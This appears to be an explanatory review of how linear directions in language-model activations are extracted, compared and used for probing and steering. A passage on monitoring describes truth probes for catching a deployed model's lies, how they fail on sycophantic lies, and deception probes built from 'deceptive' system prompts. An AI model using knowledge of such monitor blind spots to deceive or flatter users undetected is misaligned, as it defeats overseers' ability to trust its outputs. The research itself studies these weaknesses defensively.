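# Shared directions in neural network activations across tasks and prompts

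## What it means for a direction to be shared

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that people didn't design and can't interpret just by looking at them. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to recognisable things, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model is about to refuse a request, or which language it will answer in. A direction is a vector in the space of these numbers. Only its orientation matters, so researchers usually scale its length to one. They can use a good direction to predict something about the model's output, and sometimes to change it.

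Researchers compute each such direction by running the model on examples of a particular task, written in a particular prompt template, which is a fixed wording or format for the task. A different template might have produced a different direction, and a different task very likely would have. Some researchers therefore average the directions found separately on several prompts, questions or tasks, and hope that the averaged direction works on new cases. Published results are mixed on whether directions are shared, partly because "shared" can mean several things.

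### From text to logits

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, which the model's layers revise one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as a set of layers around a running total, which they called the residual stream. This total is a vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer applies a linear map to the current vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. If h₅ is the activation after layer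 5, then h₅ = h₄ + (whatever layer 5 computed from h₄). Each layer includes attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information between token positions.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the architecture gives no reason to expect the seventeenth entry of an activation to mean anything by itself, which is why people look for directions.

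After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token corresponds to one row of the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the rescaled activation, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, 1, 4), and the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" were (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The logit for Paris is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 and the logit for Rome is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, a gap of one. Subtracting the Rome row from the Paris row gives (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with the activation is 2 − 1 = 1, the same gap. This difference is a readout direction, a direction whose dot product with the activation predicts an output or a property of the output. Its third entry is zero, so raising the activation's third entry from 4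 to 40 adds 36 to both logits and leaves the gap at one.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Few properties of interest have their own row in the unembedding matrix, so researchers find the readout direction from data. They usually train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, on activations with known labels and use its weight vector as the direction. A simpler method is to subtract the mean activation of one class of examples from the mean of the other, which gives the difference-in-means direction.

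Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC on a new task and still need a new cut-off to flag positive examples there.

Another way to read activations, the logit lens, requires no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix at an earlier layer to see which tokens the activation is already closest to. The related Jacobian lens also uses output gradients averaged over many prompts. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

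These observations show what a person can extract from an activation, which may or may not be what the rest of the network uses. Testing that requires an intervention. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation and lets the remaining layers run. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. In the notation of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), with activation x and a direction r of length one, steering replaces x with x + αr, where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces it with x − (x·r)r. In the toy example, ablating the Paris-minus-Rome direction turns (2, 1, 4) into (1.5, 1.5, 4), and the two cities tie at 5.5. Subtracting the whole vector (1, −1, 0) changes the activation more, to (1, 2, 4), and puts Rome ahead by one.

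In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, across several model families. The best layer for doing so varied with the model and the language pair, and ablating the direction did not fully erase the language from the activations. The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered prompts whose answer was "London" towards "Paris". This changed the completions at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer, where people usually steer.

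Patching copies an activation from another run instead of computing a direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about where a building stands, so the comparison doesn't reveal whatever handles those common features. They warn that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to get it. Function vectors combine patching and steering. Researchers take a vector from attention-head outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task and add it to the model's activations on another prompt, and the model then performs the task.

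### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a single direction can represent a concept is older than transformers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its prominence to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues noticed regularities in the word vectors of a recurrent network. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If so, one fixed offset turns the vector for any male word into the vector for its female counterpart, and any such pair of words should be enough to find it.

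That was already a claim about shared directions, and it held better on some analogy tests than on others. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on tests of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but below 30% on a larger and more varied set of analogies.

The modern wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper led by Elhage: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Much of the early support came from probes. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for black versus white discs were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board state linearly, in terms of whose discs they were rather than their colour.

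Later writers split the hypothesis into a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because language models arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. It also has to distinguish whether a linear readout can recover the feature from whether later computation uses it. That seems right, and it means that sharing has to be tested, because establishing a direction on one dataset does not establish it on others.

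Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces directions to be shared. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, and the model uses the same one for every prompt. If one fixed readout direction w recovers a feature in every context, then activations with the same feature value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component that the readout detects therefore lies in a subspace common to all contexts. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would share a direction but differ in how far their activations extend along it.

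The argument is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion. Its premise is that a single readout works in every context, which is the point in dispute for a property like truthfulness. The argument does not rule out a network that encodes truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic, with later layers reconciling the two.

### Alignment, prediction and control

Directions found on two tasks can be shared geometrically, meaning that they point the same way. Researchers usually measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction can also show predictive transfer, meaning that researchers can find it on one task and use it to separate the examples in another without refitting. Causal transfer further requires that steering along the direction, or ablating it, changes the model's behaviour on the other task too.

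Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues made similar distinctions in 2024 and showed that a suitable inner product unifies the notions they distinguished. The proof covers the last layer and concepts that come in pairs of words, and elsewhere the notions differ.

Two tasks can share a direction even though changing the activation along it affects the answer to only one of them. Suppose the toy vocabulary also includes the tokens "yes" and "no", with rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and that a yes/no quiz and a geography task both yield the direction (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1. Subtracting five times that direction from (2, 1, 4) flips the quiz answer from "yes" to "no". The same subtraction on the geography task leaves Paris ahead of Rome by one, as before.

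Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this in general form using the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For small pushes, steering with a vector v at strength α changes the logits by roughly αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. Any vector that J sends to zero has no effect, so adding it to v can give a vector that points in a different direction but has the same effect as v. J also depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt can have a strong effect on another. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise cautions that the effect of a fixed steering vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

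In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into many simpler features, each with its own direction) to find the features most aligned with a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Some of these features also ranked high on a separate measure of how sensitive the model's true/false answer was to them. Ablating those flipped the answer on 13–27% of statements. Ablating aligned features that ranked low on sensitivity flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Although the low-sensitivity features had rather little effect on the model's answers, ablating them changed the probe's score much more than ablating the high-sensitivity ones did.

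Probes from two tasks can classify each other's examples without pointing in similar directions if the activations carry the same information in more than one dimension. Suppose true statements always give activations that begin (1, 1) and false ones activations that begin (−1, −1). A probe trained on one task might have the direction (1, 0, 0) and a probe trained on another (0, 1, 0). The two directions are perpendicular, yet each probe classifies the other task's examples perfectly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains that only the dimensions in which the data vary affect a probe's performance, whereas ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally. Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead weights the dimensions by the covariance of the activations.

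Real models have this redundancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe to detect truth in many kinds of statement at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified every kind of statement well. Because every probe was trained on all these kinds of statement, the result is evidence that many usable directions exist, but weaker evidence about what a probe trained on a single task would find.

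A direction can also predict a distinction on new prompts without controlling the model's behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) started from the finding that human gamblers take different risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated "paper" outcomes from "realised" ones. It also separated new prompts, including some written by a different model. They then steered along it while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean bet rose by about 7 francs when they steered towards "realised" and by about 12 when they steered equally hard towards "paper", whereas a direction that controlled the bet should raise it one way and lower it the other.

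That null result concerns one small model and one rather indirect behaviour. But Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a gap between probing and steering even where steering works. They compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions either matched the best probes or lay further toward the plain difference in means.

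### What a monitor needs

Monitoring is the clearest case where it matters in practice whether a direction is shared. A developer who wants to catch a model lying can run a truth probe on its activations while it talks to users. But the developer has to build the probe from prompts written in advance, and the lies that matter will occur in new conversations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte call the transfer of probes "notoriously brittle", citing work in which negating the statements or changing the prompt format was enough to stop probes from transferring.

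In the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to a science question because a user with an impressive biography prefers another. AUROC fell to about 0.55, barely above chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did well on everything, so a direction that covered sycophancy did exist, but training on the narrower sets had not produced it.

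A developer who wants to detect lies needs only predictive transfer, meaning that a probe's score separates lies from honest answers in conversations outside its training data. Two probes need not point the same way, and the model need not use the information they pick up. Steering the model to be more honest requires causal transfer, which a high AUROC on the new task does not establish.

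## Extracting a direction for each prompt or task

Researchers have several methods for turning a prompt or a dataset into a direction. Two methods applied to the same activations can give nearly perpendicular directions, so a comparison between tasks means little unless we know what each method captures.

### The gradient of a logit difference

One method uses the gradient of an output score as the direction. Suppose a model is given a photo and completes the sentence "The quality of the image is". Let the score s be the logit for "good" minus the logit for "poor". The gradient of s with respect to an activation h gives the rate at which s changes with each entry of h. For a small step of fixed length, moving h along the gradient raises s the most. Computing the gradient takes one run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. The method needs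 no labels and gives a separate direction for each prompt.

At the last layer, though, these separate directions are nearly identical, and a short derivation explains why. Before applying the unembedding matrix, many models divide h by its root mean square, rms(h) = √(‖h‖²/d), where ‖h‖ is the length of h and d is its number of entries. They also multiply each entry by a fixed weight, which amounts to rescaling the columns of the unembedding matrix. If w is the "good" row minus the "poor" row after that rescaling, then

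s = w·h / rms(h).

A small change in h changes the numerator at the rate w and the denominator at the rate h/(d·rms(h)). With ĥ standing for h/rms(h), the quotient rule gives

∇s = (w − (w·ĥ)ĥ/d) / rms(h).

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Lost in Read-out*, a study of how vision-language models judge photos. The photo and the prompt affect the gradient only through h. Dividing by rms(h) changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The subtracted term is the part of w that lies along h. It drops out because the model divides out the length of h, so stretching h can't change the score. The remainder has cosine √(1 − c²) with w, where c is the cosine between w and h.

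In the earlier toy example, with h = (2, 1, 4) and w = (1, −1, 0), c is 0.15. The gradient points along (0.90, −1.05, −0.19), which has a cosine of 0.99 with w. In a real model c can be much smaller, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016. If c were that small, the gradient's cosine with w would be 0.9999.

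For Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Li and colleagues computed one fixed readout direction from the weights and compared it with the mean of the exact gradients over 2,000 photos, all under one prompt. The cosine was 0.9999 for the 4B and 27B models and 0.99998 for the 9B model. A mean can hide variation between photos, but the formula allows little of it unless some activations point strongly along w.

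Agreement between last-layer gradients is weak evidence that a model handles two prompts alike, because the agreement comes from the final matrix and depends on keeping the same answer words. Li and colleagues rewrote one neuron in the last layer so that it added a better estimate of quality along the "good" minus "poor" direction. In the two models they checked, this also improved the photo rankings from "sharp" versus "blurry", but it hardly changed the rankings from a yes/no question about quality.

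Gradients at earlier layers can differ between prompts. By the chain rule, the gradient at an earlier layer is Jᵀ∇s, where J is the Jacobian from the earlier activation to the last one. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, J is the identity matrix plus the contributions of the layers in between. The identity part passes w back unchanged. The rest depends on the input, because attention heads copy from different positions in different prompts and many neurons respond only to some inputs. These input-dependent terms build up over more layers when the activation is earlier, which is why the Jacobian lens averages J over many prompts.

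Li and colleagues also tried putting their rewritten neuron in earlier layers while still writing along the last-layer direction. It worked about as well as in the last layer when placed at layer 16 or later (of 24) in their smallest model, and at layer 14 or later (of 32) in the 4B model. It did worse in earlier layers, perhaps only because early activations give the neuron less information about quality.

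### Forced answers and differences in means

Instead of asking what would change the answer, a researcher can supply the answer and see what it changes. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, writes "Yes" as the model's own reply to a question q, saves the activation at that token, does the same with "No", and subtracts:

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q).

This takes one question and two runs of the model, or four if the researcher averages over two system prompts as Armstrong does. The resulting direction represents what an answer leaves in the residual stream for later tokens, which may differ from what made the model likely to say yes.

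Before the first layer, an activation depends only on its token, so the direction d(q) is the "Yes" embedding minus the "No" embedding for every question q. Agreement between questions is therefore trivial at that point. The question can affect d(q) only after attention has copied information about it into the answer token's activation.

The difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, needs examples of two classes but no training, and two or three examples of each class can be enough. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied models that answer requests by calling a tool, such as a weather service or a calendar. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests. Subtracting the mean for tool a from the mean for tool b gave a direction for switching the model from a to b.

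With so few examples, the choice of examples matters. When Wu and colleagues used a single request per tool, the number of successful switches in their last-layer test varied by up to 56 out of 210 between random draws of requests. Results were steadier with four requests per tool.

Matched pairs help because subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built deception pairs from 306 true facts. In each pair, the assistant begins stating the same fact, and only the system prompt differs, calling the assistant either honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the statement could still end truthfully or falsely. The difference in means includes any consistent effect of the system prompt, which may be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the word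 "deceptive", and more pairs of the same kind would not separate the two.

### Why probe weights need not follow the class difference

A logistic probe gives an example x the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+b)) of belonging to the positive class. Training chooses w and b to make the correct labels probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Bajwa and Poesio first rescale every entry of the activations to zero mean and unit variance, as researchers often do. Comparing the resulting weights with a difference in means requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding entry, which undoes the rescaling.

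Even after that correction, the two directions can differ a lot. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and the same mathematics applies to activations. If one electrode records a signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, the best readout of the signal subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it records none of the signal, because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat.

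In their two-dimensional example, the positive class has mean (1.5, 0) and the negative class has mean (−1.5, 0), so the difference in means is (3, 0) and only the first entry's mean differs between the classes. Within each class, the noise has variance 1.02 in the first entry and 0.15 in the second, with covariance −0.30. Because the covariance is negative, the second entry tends to be low when noise makes the first entry high.

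For classes like these, with normally distributed noise and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3).

That direction is (1, 2), 63° from the difference in means. Projecting onto it leaves the gap between the class means at 3 but reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42. With a cut-off halfway between the class means, the error rate drops from about 7% to 1%.

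Another task might have the same two means but a noise covariance of +0.30. Its best classifier points along (1, −2), and the cosine between the two probes is −0.6. Someone comparing only the weights might conclude that the tasks represent the property in nearly opposite ways, even though only the noise differs. The (1, 2) probe still has an AUROC of 0.90 on the new task.

Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a single probe's weight vector w by the covariance matrix of all the data recovers, up to scale, how the property shows up in the measurements. In the first task, with equally large classes, that matrix has 3.27 and −0.30 in its top row and −0.30 and 0.15 in its bottom row, so (1, 2) becomes (2.67, 0), which points along the difference in means. Multiplying the other task's probe by that task's covariance matrix also gives (2.67, 0).

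In real models, two directions can also be nearly orthogonal and still rank inputs similarly. Li and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict human ratings of photos from the activation just before the final rescaling. They compared its weights with the "good" minus "poor" readout direction for the same activation. Across five models, the cosine was between 0.03 and 0.05, not far above what two random directions would give. Yet the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.67 to 0.91, depending on the model and the dataset. Part of the remaining disagreement arose because the models' answers weighted colourfulness more and sharpness less than human raters did.

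In the same study, Li and colleagues fitted the regression separately on two halves of their photos, and the weights from the two halves had cosines of only 0.59 to 0.79. A cosine of 0.7 between probes from different tasks could therefore be about as high as the cosine between two probes from the same task.

### Which recipe steers better

In the two-dimensional example, steering along (1, 2) takes a step of (0.6, 1.2) to move the probe's score from one class mean to the other. This step moves the first entry only a fifth of the way between the classes, and the second entry by about three standard deviations of its noise. The probe's score would indicate a complete change of class, but the activation would be in a region where activations from either class are rare. A step along the difference in means would land on the other class's mean.

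This is a reason to expect differences in means to steer better and probes to detect better, in line with Sadeghi and Becker's results on truthfulness and sentiment. Bajwa and Poesio tested this expectation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To compare the recipes, they scaled each direction so that one unit covered the gap between the class means. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic probes detected better and differences in means steered better. For sycophancy, differences in means detected better and logistic probes steered better. They attribute the reversal partly to the data, so the rule seems to be a reasonable default that can fail on a new behaviour.

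Wu and colleagues compared directions from activations with directions from the output weights. A direction built from tool requests might work merely by raising the logit of the target tool's name, so they also steered along the name's output direction, which is the unembedding row for its first token, rescaled as in the derivation above. They gave both directions the same length and tried to switch the model's call on 210 ordered pairs of tools, using requests not used to build the directions. They also removed the component of the activation difference along the difference between the two tools' output directions, then scaled the remainder back to full length.

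| Model and layer | Activation difference | Same, without its output part | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 |

*Calls switched to the target tool, out of 210 pairs. Random directions switched at most three.*

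In the middle layers, the activation difference clearly worked best, and its effect barely depended on its output part. At the last layer, it worked only through that part and did worse than the plain output direction. The middle-layer advantage covers a limited range of depths. About 70% of the way through Gemma and Llama, an output direction that also subtracted the source tool's row already did as well. Still, the result fits the argument about Jacobians that, in the middle of a network, later layers respond to directions that can't be found from the unembedding matrix alone.

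If noise cancellation hurts steering, correcting the activation difference for noise should make steering worse. Wu and colleagues also tested this, multiplying the difference by an estimate of Σ⁻¹ from the example requests. The corrected direction switched 14 to 20 more pairs than the uncorrected difference at Gemma's middle layer, and between 4 more and 18 fewer everywhere else. These results are weak evidence either way, because two requests per tool give only a rough estimate of Σ.

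### Layer, token position and sign

With every method, the researcher must also choose a layer, and the best layer depends on the purpose. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering with a direction could be well before the best layer for detection. This makes sense because steering only works if later layers act on the change, whereas a probe only needs the information to be present.

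Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result. Armstrong avoids this by choosing the layer on half of the question subjects and testing on the other half. Wu and colleagues chose the middle layers in the table using the same requests they scored. When they kept those layers but held out different requests, activation differences still beat output directions for all three models.

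The token position limits what a direction can contain and what it can change. An intervention at the last layer and the last prompt token affects only the next token. In the study by Wu and colleagues, four of the tools had names starting with "get", and last-layer steering never switched a call from one of these to another in the eight main models. The next token was "get" for either tool, and the model then completed the original name. Reading activations at the final prompt token has a similar limit, because the model may be preparing only the first piece of its answer there.

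When a property belongs to a whole passage, researchers can use the last token, average over all the tokens, or train a weighting. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best method depended on the behaviour. They excluded the system prompt for deception because it contains the label in plain words, and the user's false claim for sycophancy because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising falsehood. They also excluded chat formatting from the high-stakes data, where it made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. It was identical in both classes, so including it would have diluted the signal.

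Extraction methods differ in how they set a direction's sign. A difference in means points towards whichever class the researcher calls positive, and the labels set the sign of a logistic probe in the same way. Some other methods return an axis whose sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to orient it, for example by comparing it with the difference in means.

Using the same sign convention for every prompt does not guarantee that the resulting directions have the same meaning. For the questions "Is this photo sharp?" and "Is this photo blurry?", the last-layer gradient of "Yes" minus "No" is almost the same vector, even though "Yes" means sharp in the first case and blurry in the second. The rest of the network can also reverse a direction's effect. Armstrong found questions for which pushing along the model's general "Yes" direction made "Yes" less likely. Averaging over prompts can therefore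 cancel a real signal if some of the directions point the opposite way.

### Accurate probes from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe's accuracy on new examples can't by itself establish that the model represents the property being probed, because random features give accurate probes too. With enough random nonlinear functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth function of that input. A wide network with random weights computes such functions without having learned anything.

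They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around: it fits a linear map from the known properties z to the activations f and measures how much of the activations' variance the map explains. If W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and offset, the score is

R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where E is an average over inputs. A score near 1 means that the activations contain little besides these properties. Spectral concentration looks at the few directions in which the activations vary most, as many as there are independent properties, and measures how much of the variation along them is linear in the properties. The remaining diagnostic is transfer from one condition to another.

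Kutluozen and colleagues tested these measures in a simulation where they knew the true coordinates behind each input. They turned each point in a square into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a small network. From a width of about 100, probes recovered the point's two coordinates almost perfectly, both in networks with random weights and in networks trained on the task. Reverse predictivity, however, levelled off near 0.2 for random networks, while at a width of 1,024 it was 0.78 for a trained network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The two directions of greatest variance accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the penalised network and about 25% in the random one. The random network matched the trained networks on transfer only at large widths.

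All the pretrained models in their study are vision models. In one of them, DINOv3-B/16, a probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. When they moved a probe from one drawing style to another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for random weights. The trained model scored well above the random one in both cases, so some of what the probe found came from training.

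We don't yet know how language models would score. A low reverse predictivity would be unsurprising for a property like truthfulness, because a language model represents many other things and one property can account for only a small part of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underrate properties on low-variance directions. Transfer is the most relevant of their tests for deciding whether tasks share a direction.

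Random-weight controls are easy to run, and other studies have run them with fairly reassuring results. Li and colleagues found that a photo-quality probe on a trained image encoder reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with human ratings. A probe on the same encoder with random weights reached 0.56, which was below the correlation for the model's own answer. Armstrong tested whether the similarity of two questions' "Yes" minus "No" directions predicts how much answering one shifts the answer to the other. The rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.85 in trained models. With random weights, it stayed within 0.13 of zero in 10 of 12 models, and in the other two it was −0.31 and 0.19.

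A control with random weights doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting the topic of the prompt. To check for that, Wu and colleagues gave only the user's request to a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector. The encoder identified the right tool about as well as the language model's activations did. On a benchmark where the candidate tools were similar to one another, the activations did worse than the encoder in two of three models.

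## Measuring how closely two directions align

The standard measure of alignment is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so opposite directions have a value of −1. A value such as 0.3 has no fixed meaning. It can occur when two tasks share little, or when they share a single direction but the researcher had too few examples to estimate it well.

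### How large a cosine arises by chance

To find the typical cosine between two random vectors, we can rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis and scale the other to length one. Their cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which gives the earlier figure of 0.016 when d is 4,096.

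By that standard, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance, but the two vectors still overlap very little. They are 84° apart, and the part of one that lies along the other has only 0.1² = 1% of its squared length. Steering along the first direction would take a push of ten units to move an activation one unit along the second, and nearly all of that push would be perpendicular to the second.

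For directions from a real model, a cosine of 0.1 may not exceed chance. The 1/√d formula assumes that every orientation is equally likely, but activations vary mostly within a small part of the space. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 200, out of 8,192. Random vectors that vary freely in only 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which computed directions for 1,036 concepts from sets of stories, reports a median cosine of 0.163 between the direction for warmth versus coldness and the other 1,035. Control directions are a more realistic baseline than random vectors. Researchers extract them from the same activations by the same method, but with irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

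### How noise lowers the cosine

Suppose unlimited examples of one task would give the direction u, and unlimited examples of another would give v, both of length one. With limited examples, the researcher gets a = u + e and b = v + f, where e and f are independent noise. In many dimensions, e and f are nearly perpendicular to each other and to u and v, so a·b is close to u·v, the true cosine. But the noise makes both vectors longer, since ‖a‖² is about 1 + ‖e‖² and ‖b‖² is about 1 + ‖f‖². The measured cosine is a·b divided by ‖a‖‖b‖, so it is closer to zero than the true cosine.

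The amount of shrinkage depends on how well each estimate reproduces itself. If the researcher estimates u again from fresh examples, the two estimates have a dot product of about 1 and squared lengths of about 1 + ‖e‖². Their cosine is r₁ = 1/(1 + ‖e‖²). Calling the equivalent figure for the other task r₂,

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂).

If the true cosine is 0.6 and both r₁ and r₂ are 0.5, the observed cosine is 0.3. Two tasks with the same direction would have an observed cosine of only 0.5.

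Charles Spearman published this correction for correlations between noisy measurements in 1904. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how reproducible a difference in means should be. Let n be the number of examples per class, and let ρ be the distance between the class means, in units of the standard deviation of a single entry within a class. In those units, averaging leaves noise of variance 1/n in each entry of each class mean. The difference between the means has noise of 2/n per entry, or 2d/n over all d entries, compared with a squared signal of ρ². Two independent estimates should therefore have a cosine of about

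r = 1 / (1 + 2d/(nρ²)).

Varshney measured a ρ of about 61 for harmful versus harmless prompts at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 entries. With 256 prompts per class split into two halves of 128, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.9937 between the halves, and the measured value was 0.9939. This test used a very easy distinction and plenty of data. At the same ρ but with two examples per class, as in the tool-calling experiments by Wu and colleagues, the formula would give a cosine of 0.71, so two identical directions would look about 45° apart.

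Researchers can apply the correction without knowing ρ by splitting the examples into halves at random, computing a direction from each half, and averaging the cosine between the two directions over many splits. This average, r, gives the reproducibility of a direction computed from half the examples. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts it to the reproducibility for the full sample, so a split-half cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67.

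In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) made this check for a sentiment direction, using pairs of messages in which one writer is pleased and the other annoyed about the same topic. They kept each topic within one half of the data, since a topic in both halves would have raised the agreement. Across four models, the split-half cosine was 0.74–0.87 in English, 0.59–0.76 in Hausa and 0.10–0.40 in Yoruba. For the lowest Yoruba value, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a cosine of only 0.18 between directions from two full-size Yoruba samples. A probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of unseen Yoruba messages correctly. A low cosine between this Yoruba direction and an English one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the languages share a sentiment direction.

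The method used to compute a direction also affects its reproducibility. In all 23 comparisons that Said and colleagues could make, differences in means had higher split-half cosines than logistic probe weights from the same data. Measuring reproducibility first is therefore especially important when comparing probe weights. If reproducibility is very low, the correction becomes unstable because it divides by a small and uncertain number, and the only real remedy is to use more examples.

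Split halves can also provide evidence that two similar directions are distinct. *From Stories to Features* used 500 stories per side in each half. Every concept in three models was close to its nearest other concept, but the separation between them was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the direction.

All of this assumes that the noise in the two directions is independent. If both come from the same prompts, they share part of their noise, which raises the cosine. Varshney extracted a refusal direction from a model and from compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits, using the same 89 prompts per class each time. The cosine between the original and the 8-bit copy was 0.9999, higher than the split-half cosine of about 0.98 within either model. Directions from independent samples of prompts would not have agreed so closely. The cosine between the original and the 4-bit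 copy was 0.965, lower than the split-half cosine of 0.980 within that copy. The gap was more than twice the spread between splits, so compression to 4 bits rotated the direction slightly.

### Comparing probes by their scores

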